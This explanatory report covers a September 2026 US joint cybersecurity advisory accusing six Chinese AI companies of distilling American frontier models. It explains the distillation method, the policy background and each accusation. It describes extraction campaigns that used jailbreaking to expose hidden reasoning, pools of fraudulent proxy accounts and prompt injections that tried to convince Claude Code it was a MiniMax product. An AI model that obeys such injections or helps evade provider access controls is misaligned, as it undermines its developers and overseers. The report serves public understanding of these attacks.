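# The September 2026 US advisory on Chinese distillation of American AI models

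## What is distillation, and when do the agencies call it malicious?

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers have used it for more than a decade, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued joint cybersecurity advisory AA26-251A, whose title includes the phrase "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". The advisory accuses six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training their models on answers extracted in bulk from American ones. The American models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

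The agencies call distillation "legitimate and useful" in the same document. Their accusation therefore depends on a distinction between ordinary and malicious distillation, which is hard to judge without knowing what a distiller does.

### How a language model works, and who can reach it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ones its developers want.

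Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text. They then train it further on examples of requests with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary.

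A provider is a company that offers access to its own model. The providers in this dispute keep their frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, on computers they control. Customers use these models through a chat window or an API, which lets software send requests and receive answers. They get the model's text but not its parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and run it.

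In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the model in training is the student.

### The original method

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They wanted to reduce the computing needed to run "ensembles", groups of networks whose averaged predictions are better than those of any single member. Ensembles take too much computing to offer to large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that one small model could learn what an ensemble had learned, and the Google team found a more general way to do it.

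They proposed training the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers as well as the right one. An image classifier given a photograph of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only the word "BMW". A student that copies the whole set of probabilities also learns which things resemble each other, and therefore something of how the teacher generalises to new pictures.

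Write pᵢ for the probability the teacher gives to answer i, and qᵢ for the student's. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts nearly everything on one answer, and the small probabilities, where much of the information sits, then barely affect the sum. So Hinton and colleagues flattened both distributions with a "temperature" T. If zᵢ is the raw score a network computes for answer i, then

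qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. At T = 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards. Where the researchers knew the correct answers they added a second loss term for them, usually with a considerably lower weight.

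On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's estimates of how much other digits looked like one. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. In speech recognition, a single network trained to match an ensemble of ten kept more than 80% of the accuracy the ensemble had gained over one network.

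A conference rejected the paper, according to Quanta Magazine, but language models soon grew so expensive to run that many researchers turned to distillation. One early example, from 2019, was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT.

### What a customer of a closed model can do

To use this loss, the distiller needs the teacher's probabilities, which a laboratory can read at every token if it owns the teacher or has downloaded it. A customer of a closed API usually cannot see them, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, knows of no evidence that the Chinese companies have obtained them.

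What the customer can do is send many requests, save the answers, and train the student to predict those answers. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the negative log-probability that the student gives to each token in turn, added up over the answer:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the arithmetic would be the same if people had written the answers. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April that distillation is now commonly used to produce training data this way, and that this is "somewhat different" from the 2015 form (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

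To see what gets lost, suppose the teacher has reached the words "Tomorrow will be" and, for the next word, gives "sunny" a probability of 0.7, "cloudy" 0.2 and "windy" 0.1. Before training, the student gives each word a probability of one third.

A training step on the full probabilities changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's. "Sunny" goes up by 0.37 units, "cloudy" goes down by 0.13 and "windy" goes down by 0.23. The student learns from this one case that "cloudy" is more likely than "windy".

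Now suppose the distiller has only the text, and the text reads "sunny". The training step treats that word as if the teacher had given it a probability of 1. "Sunny" goes up by 0.67, and "cloudy" and "windy" both go down by 0.33, so the step no longer reflects the difference between the teacher's probabilities for those two words. In three answers out of ten, the text will contain one of the other words instead, and the step will push the student towards that word.

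Over many samples, the pushes average out to what the full probabilities would have given. A hundred answers would contain "sunny" about 70 times, "cloudy" about 20 and "windy" about 10. In practice the same half-sentence rarely comes up a hundred times, so the averaging happens across similar ones. The student can therefore learn the same thing from API text, but the text is noisier, so the distiller needs more of it. Hinton and colleagues noted that full probabilities carry more information per example, so the student can often learn from much less data.

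A customer can also use the teacher as a judge. The student writes answers, the teacher scores them, and the customer uses the scores to train the student through reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj counts this as distillation in today's loose sense, even though none of the teacher's text has to enter the student's training data. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives a less clear case in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A team uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The tool then cleans a huge number of documents, and a new model trains on the result. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious answer.

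None of these methods copies the teacher's parameters, which stay on the provider's machines. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of a developer's work but cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

### Ordinary uses

Most uses of distillation are uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. In August 2026, Meta distilled its much larger Muse Spark into Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer. By Meta's account in IT-Online, the first phase of training used "logit distillation", in which the student model learns to match the teacher model's raw scores, much as in 2015. Later training included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "on-policy" distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it. Meta could use these methods because it owns both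 models.

Open-weight models give outsiders similar freedom, as far as the licence allows. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists generating training data for other models among the intended uses. According to Lambert, the American company Nvidia also distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open-weight models. *AI Essentials*, from the start-up advocacy group Engine, explains that start-ups use distillation to get a small model for one job, such as reading medical records or legal contracts.

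Providers of closed models generally forbid customers to use their APIs to build competing models. Lambert, whose Olmo models learned partly from closed ones, calls such distillation a grey area and says that providers have largely left the rule unenforced. Academics routinely distill closed models, and Toner says the field mostly accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial rival. Rival companies do it too. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, replied that AI companies generally distill one another. When counsel asked if that was a yes, he said "Partly". The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies extracted from.

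American industry and the White House both defend legitimate uses of distillation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation. OpenAI and Google, two of the four providers in the advisory, signed it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, called legitimate distillation "a vital part" of the AI ecosystem in an April memo that Gizmodo quotes.

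### Where the agencies draw the line

In their executive summary, the agencies object to the scale of the distillation and say that it targets "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities", evades access limits, and breaches American companies' terms of use. They use the word "malicious" there without defining it, and they set no number of requests at which distillation becomes "industrial".

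Distillation uses the same training loss for a thousand answers as for a million, but the number of answers affects the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for developers of frontier models, lists the number of outputs a distiller can collect among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes. The agencies also treat volume as a sign of intent. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them on query counts that run from thousands to millions on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use".

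The complaint about restricted capabilities is the one most directly about training, because it concerns what the student model learns. It covers two different kinds of restriction. The provider withholds a hidden chain of thought from every customer, and a distiller has to trick the model into writing it out. But the agencies also list question answering and creative writing among the capabilities DeepSeek extracted, and any paying customer gets those, so the restriction can only be on who may ask or what they may do with the answers.

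The agencies describe Chinese companies using intermediaries that disguise who is asking, and getting around rules that close American models to their region. This evasion affects only how the companies get access, since the same answers produce the same student model whether or not the account is disguised.

The terms of use, which are primarily contractual, limit who may use the service and what customers may build with its outputs. The ban on competing models is the only one of the agencies' objections that applies to training itself, and it depends on the purpose of the training rather than its method. An American start-up that paid full price under its own name would break the same rule if it trained a rival chatbot on the answers, whereas a developer who ran the same procedure on Muse Glimmer would be doing what Meta suggests.

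The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI used. It is an open-weight model from OpenAI that anyone can run without an OpenAI account. The Frontier Model Forum classes distillation from an open model under a permissive licence as authorised, so this entry is a poor example of malicious distillation.

Some critics would drop the word distillation because so much of the complaint is about access. Lambert would call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", and Sokhansanj wants policy to target fraudulent accounts and leave the technique alone. That would cover most of what the agencies describe, but not all of it. In its announcement, carried in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA also objects that Chinese companies keep closing the gap without paying for the research, computing and electricity that frontier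 models require, and that China's military benefits. A Chinese company that used a genuine account and paid its bill in full would still avoid most of those costs.

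## What is the advisory, and what led to it?

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory, numbered AA26-251A, on 8 September 2026. The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. The FBI investigates crime and foreign espionage inside the United States.

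The agencies marked the document TLP:CLEAR, the Traffic Light Protocol label for information that anyone may share. They say they want to alert "organizations" in general, but most of the advice is for American AI companies. Some of it concerns cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single API.

After a summary, the agencies set out their accusations company by company. They then classify the companies' methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems. According to SecureWorld, they also add four tactics not yet in the catalogue and recommend defences.

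In the summary, the agencies make three requests of American AI companies. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act on what they find. The second is to subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. The third is for model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, because any one of them may be unable to see a campaign spread across several services.

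### What an advisory can do

CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines a cybersecurity advisory as detailed information about a threat, including the attackers' tactics, with recommended actions for detecting and countering it. A joint advisory comes from several agencies, sometimes in more than one country. Only American agencies signed this one, although they call for a response that includes "allied nations".

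Following an advisory is voluntary. CISA can issue compulsory instructions, called binding operational directives, but under the definition in its *BOD 16-02* (2016) they apply only to federal departments and agencies, so CISA could not have used one to make OpenAI or Anthropic change its defences. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, could only "strongly urge" AI companies to act.

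The advisory has no direct legal effect on the six Chinese companies. It is neither a criminal charge nor a sanction, and the agencies could publish it without proving their claims in court.

Advisories about China usually concern hacking. In late August 2026, for example, the American Hospital Association notified hospitals of one in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In April, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from other countries issued another, about a change in Chinese hackers' methods. According to Lawfare, the hackers were moving to networks of hijacked smart devices.

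The September advisory is an odd fit beside these. The agencies accuse named companies, including the e-commerce giant Alibaba, of sending requests to commercial services and training on the answers. A hacker has no right to enter a hospital's network at all, but the providers sell answers to the public and object to who bought them, how the buyers got access and what they did next. Still, security teams often deal with fake accounts and disguised traffic, so an advisory is a reasonable way to describe them. SecureWorld interprets the use of MITRE ATLAS as a sign that the government wants companies to treat the matter as the work of an adversary, not as a business dispute. It also finds the advisory more detailed than most about who took what.

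CISA's definition of an advisory mentions "state-sponsored cyber activity" as a typical subject. In this advisory, the agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out, being aware of a campaign is different from directing it, and "likely" weakens even the claim of awareness.

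### The companies' complaints in February

American companies made the first accusations. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. That month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, The Next Web reported. Google disclosed an extraction attempt that used about 100,000 queries.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

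MiniMax therefore accounted for about four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about one per cent, although DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three and comes first in the agencies' advisory. The count covers only Claude, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other providers. The count also doesn't measure how useful each exchange was. A request that makes Claude write out its reasoning may help a distiller more than a routine coding question.

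Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is roughly 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a customer whose software uses the API. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability. It said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

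Anthropic also defended US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which some people believed were failing because Chinese companies had progressed rapidly. It said much of that progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. It added that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, so restricting them would limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

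The argument has some force, since a student model still has to go through training after the distiller has collected the answers. But Anthropic had always supported the chip restrictions, and it competes with the companies it was accusing. That is a good reason to want confirmation of its figures from someone else, though it does not make them wrong. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis of the government's response that spring, describes the debate up to then as based on disclosures by the targeted companies.

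### The White House memorandum of April

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Kratsios, its science and technology policy director, sent the heads of government departments and agencies memorandum NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the measures the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

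Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly based in China, to distil American frontier models. In a passage that Asia Times quotes, he alleged that these campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and exposed proprietary information through jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the resulting foreign models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also warned that distillers could remove the protections that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

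He made four promises, which Just Security sets out:

- The government would share information with American AI companies about distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors involved.
- It would make it easier for the companies to coordinate their defences.
- It would work with industry on best practices for identifying and stopping the campaigns.
- It would "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

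The promise on coordination addressed a problem with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Bloomberg had reported that AI companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. Just Security thinks that exchanging narrow security information would probably be lawful, but expects cautious company lawyers to withhold it until the government gives clearer guidance. The government gave such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing.

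Kratsios had promised only to explore accountability measures. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, called for specific ones and for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Just Security sees some value in the vagueness. It argues that if the aim is to make Chinese companies stop, keeping penalties in reserve gives the government leverage, since it can offer to withhold them in exchange for better conduct. This only works if the companies believe the penalties may come, and Just Security concedes that the disappointing American record on Chinese theft of intellectual property gives sceptics reason to doubt that they will.

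The timing was also delicate, because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in mid-May and Axios expected him to seek economic concessions. Still, on 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies named in Anthropic's post.

On 22 April, the day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, publish their names and report to Congress on their methods. It would also let the president freeze their assets. The committee approved these sanctions more than four months before the September advisory, although The Next Web later described the advisory as the form such complaints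 take "shortly before sanctions are discussed".

### The presidential memorandum of June

The agencies' advisory cites NSTM-4 and a broader document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. In it, he instructed the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on how to adopt and govern AI, replacing an earlier memorandum on the subject. Most of it is unrelated to distillation. For instance, Trump told officials to buy models more quickly and from several suppliers, and to ensure that no company could switch off or alter an AI system on which American forces depend.

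In the one paragraph that bears on the advisory, Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries and the directors of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may involve sharing intelligence about threats, testing AI systems with simulated attacks, vetting staff and improving data centre security. The word "willing" means that companies can decline, just as they can ignore the advisory.

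The advisory came out 25 days before the 3 October deadline. The order also helps to explain why the NSA, an intelligence agency, took on a problem that had begun as a commercial complaint. In it, Trump told the NSA's director to work on the problem through the agency's AI Security Center. He also told the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The memorandum lists eleven definitions but does not define "malicious distillation", and the agencies did not define it later either.

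### What was new in September

The general accusation predated the advisory by seven months. In July, Kratsios also accused Moonshot AI specifically of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. Anthropic had later publicly accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web. StepFun and Z.AI appear in neither Anthropic's February post nor the reported State Department warning.

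The agencies also published lists of the American models that the companies had allegedly used, 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot AI. Both lists include models from all four American providers. A single provider would struggle to compile such a list because it sees only the requests sent to its own models. Anthropic had some help from other companies, but its February figures cover only Claude.

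The agencies gave less exact figures than Anthropic had. Their summary gives one total, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", for all six companies since at least late 2024. Anthropic had already counted 16 million exchanges for three companies and one provider, so the government's total does not show how much larger the problem was than Anthropic had described.

The biggest change was in how important the agencies said distillation was to the Chinese companies. In February, Anthropic had written that their advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence.

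Just Security had looked at the scale and persistence of the campaigns in the spring and reached a weaker conclusion. It said the campaigns showed that distillation was valuable to the companies, but the public record did not yet show how central it was to any one of them. This is the safer inference, since a company can send millions of requests because the answers are cheap and somewhat useful, and still make most of its progress through its own research. Measuring how central distillation was would require knowing what share of a model's training data came from American models, and how much worse the model would be without that data.

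The agencies partly kept two of Kratsios's promises in the advisory by sharing information about tactics and actors and recommending defensive practices. They did less for coordination. SecureWorld notes that they urged competing companies to share intelligence but did not say who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have, a difficulty that had held the companies back in April. Keeping the promise to hold foreign actors accountable would require other legal powers, because an advisory carries no penalties.

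## What does the advisory accuse each of the six companies of?

The agencies say what each company allegedly took and from which American models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each have a heading and a bulleted list of models. Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI share the heading "Other companies".

Most of the model names combine a family, a size and a version number. Anthropic's Claude comes in sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, and Fable is more powerful than Opus. Google's Gemini has a fast version, Flash, and a more capable one, Pro. "Codex" in a name means that OpenAI has adapted the GPT model for programming. "Agentic" abilities are those a model needs to carry out a long task with tools, such as finding a bug in a program, fixing it and running the tests.

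| Company | Alleged period | American models | What the company sought | Chinese model that allegedly benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7; Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview; GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-4 Mini; Grok 4 | Legal work; API rule-driven tasks; writing with chain-of-thought drafts; agentic functions; question answering; coaching and assistance; "functional creation"; supervised fine-tuning; creative and occupational writing | R1 and V3 |
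| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7; GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; software engineering; mathematics | Kimi K3 (from Fable 5 data) and Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o data) |
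| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering; customer service dialogue; image and character creation; combining reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation | The Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning; reinforcement learning; supervised fine-tuning; software engineering | M2 |
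| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini | Coding; agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | None named in SecureWorld's account |

Claude appears in all six rows, OpenAI's models in every row but MiniMax's, Gemini in three and Grok in two. Four of the companies allegedly wanted help with programming, which many developers use Claude for. Anthropic has also published detailed figures on distillation, so Claude may appear so often partly because Anthropic was looking for distillation of its models.

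Several entries in the fourth column are training methods rather than abilities. The agencies list supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both for four companies. They might mean that American models wrote or graded the examples used to train the Chinese models, which is distillation. They might also mean that engineers asked Claude or GPT how to set up a training run, which is closer to getting technical advice than to distillation.

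According to The Next Web, none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. SecureWorld, the security news site CyberInsider and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quote no reply from them either. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers may advise it whether or not the accusation is true. The few replies on record respond to earlier accusations.

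### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous outside China in early 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its general-purpose model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce synthetic training data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. They say DeepSeek did this to save on computing and research, and they call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. They date the extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, although most of the twelve American models on their list came out after R1.

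The agencies also say that DeepSeek targeted "specific knowledge domains", but of the nine items they list, only legal work is clearly one. "Coach/assistant capabilities" describes what almost any chatbot does, and "functional creation optimization" could mean several things. SecureWorld reads the list as covering everything that makes a frontier model commercially valuable. That fits the entries better, but it suggests that DeepSeek was gathering broadly useful training data more than pursuing a particular secret.

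American companies had already made narrower charges. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically. Anthropic complained the same month, according to The Decoder, that DeepSeek had sought Claude's reasoning steps, data for a reward model (a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning), and answers on politically sensitive topics that would satisfy Chinese censors. The agencies' nine items include nothing about censorship. This is a little surprising, because the charge would appeal to a White House that had warned in April about models losing their political neutrality.

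DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's allegations, or to media requests for comment, when TechInformed reported on them in February. But DeepSeek had denied an older version of the charge. Its researchers told the referees of its 2025 Nature paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which may contain text from other companies' chatbots. Their denial concerned OpenAI, so it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini or Grok.

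### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and its investors include Alibaba, another of the six companies.

The charge against Moonshot is the most specific in the advisory, because the agencies match particular American models with particular Chinese ones. For DeepSeek, they list twelve source models and two DeepSeek models without saying which were used to train which. They say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They don't say how much data counts as significant, or which Moonshot models were trained on data from the other sixteen entries on Moonshot's list. One of those entries may be a duplicate, since "Nano Banana" began as a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

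Kratsios had made the Fable accusation in July, within a week of K3's release. Egypt Independent quotes him as saying the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that he was alleging distillation on a large scale. The agencies repeated the accusation almost seven weeks later and added the GPT-4o claim and the long list.

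Of the six companies, only Moonshot has a reply from this summer on record. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its corporate business, denied the distillation accusations in an interview with Chinese state media, Egypt Independent reports. He gave the interview before Kratsios spoke and well before the advisory, so he was answering the general suspicion that followed K3's release. China's commerce ministry later rejected the charge too, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

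According to CyberScoop, the agencies also accuse Moonshot of sending millions of queries to extract abilities in agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision. Anthropic listed nearly the same abilities in February, plus tool use, and counted 3.4 million exchanges. This part of the government's case may therefore come from Anthropic, and if so, it does little to confirm Anthropic's claims. Anthropic also said that Moonshot later took a more targeted approach and tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

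Training data has also moved from a Chinese model to an American one. According to Fortune, the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model, which it released in July. K2.5 belongs to the same family as K2, so if the agencies are right about K2, Inkling may have picked up some of GPT-4o's behavior through Kimi.

In November, after the advisory, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Four of the advisory's eighteen entries for Moonshot were already Google models, but none of its six lists includes a Meta model. Distilling a Meta model is not necessarily an offence in itself, because Meta permits people to generate training data with its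 open-weight Muse Glimmer.

### Alibaba

In their executive summary, the agencies say Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, used industrial-scale distillation to improve its Qwen models. That accusation has its own sentence, while Moonshot shares one with MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, although the agencies give Moonshot far more space later.

The main text contains comparatively little about Alibaba. In one sentence, the agencies say that in late 2025 it distilled "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5". The first three names overlap, because Opus and Sonnet are both sizes within the Claude 4 generation, so it is unclear how many models Alibaba allegedly used or which versions. The abilities it allegedly sought are easier to understand, since a company that runs online shops has an obvious use for better customer service dialogue. Alibaba may have wanted that as much for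 its own business as to help Qwen compete with rival models.

RANE, a risk intelligence company, counts the accusations against Alibaba among the three most significant, along with those against DeepSeek and Moonshot. That would be hard to justify from the detail in the advisory alone, but it makes more sense given Alibaba's size and Anthropic's earlier claim that Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign against Claude. If Anthropic was comparing that campaign with all the others it had reported, it would have exceeded the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. The agencies give no figure in their accusation against Alibaba.

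### MiniMax

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that makes general-purpose and coding models. In February, TechInformed reported that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the top 15 in the performance ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

The agencies say that MiniMax distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve M2. They also accuse it of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine software for internal use. This isn't distillation in the ordinary sense, because no model has to train on the resulting code. Anthropic's regional restrictions may forbid it, but programmers in other countries use Claude Code for the same purpose every day.

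The agencies say MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was one of MiniMax's own products. A prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to override its instructions. The agencies don't say in that passage whether the attempt worked.

It is also unclear why MiniMax would want this. It may have wanted to keep Claude's name out of its training data. A model trained on thousands of answers in which the assistant calls itself Claude may call itself Claude too, which would embarrass the company selling it. If the teacher model already uses the MiniMax name, nobody has to find and remove those passages. Alternatively, MiniMax might have wanted to run Claude Code under its own brand in a product or internal tool. That could well break Anthropic's terms, but it would not be distillation.

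Anthropic gave more detail than the advisory about the timing of MiniMax's campaign in a February post. It said it had caught the campaign in progress, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and had checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, The Decoder reports. The agencies also mention the 24-hour switch.

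MiniMax is the only one of the six companies not accused of distilling an OpenAI model. It may have preferred Claude and Gemini, or it may have distilled OpenAI's models without OpenAI noticing.

### StepFun

StepFun, also from Shanghai, makes the Step models. The agencies accuse it of distilling four Claude models and five GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve Step 4's coding and agentic functions.

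The charge against StepFun is one sentence long, like Alibaba's, but much more precise. The agencies give a version number for every model, name a single student model, and list abilities narrow enough to test. They also single out StepFun in their section on methods. SecureWorld reports that they describe it organising access around pools of employee accounts, with software spreading the work among them. These details suggest that someone could see how StepFun ran its operation, though the agencies could also have inferred them from the pattern of requests.

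StepFun was less well known in the United States than DeepSeek or Alibaba, so many American readers probably first heard of it through the advisory. Coverage by The Next Web, SecureWorld, CyberInsider and CyberScoop includes no denial from the company.

### Z.AI

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Its GLM-5.2 model, released in June 2026, was particularly strong at coding and creative design. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.AI's newly listed shares rose more than 1,100% through mid-July, at times valuing the company at over $127 billion, on revenue of $106 million the year before. The shares then lost 40% in two days when Moonshot launched K3.

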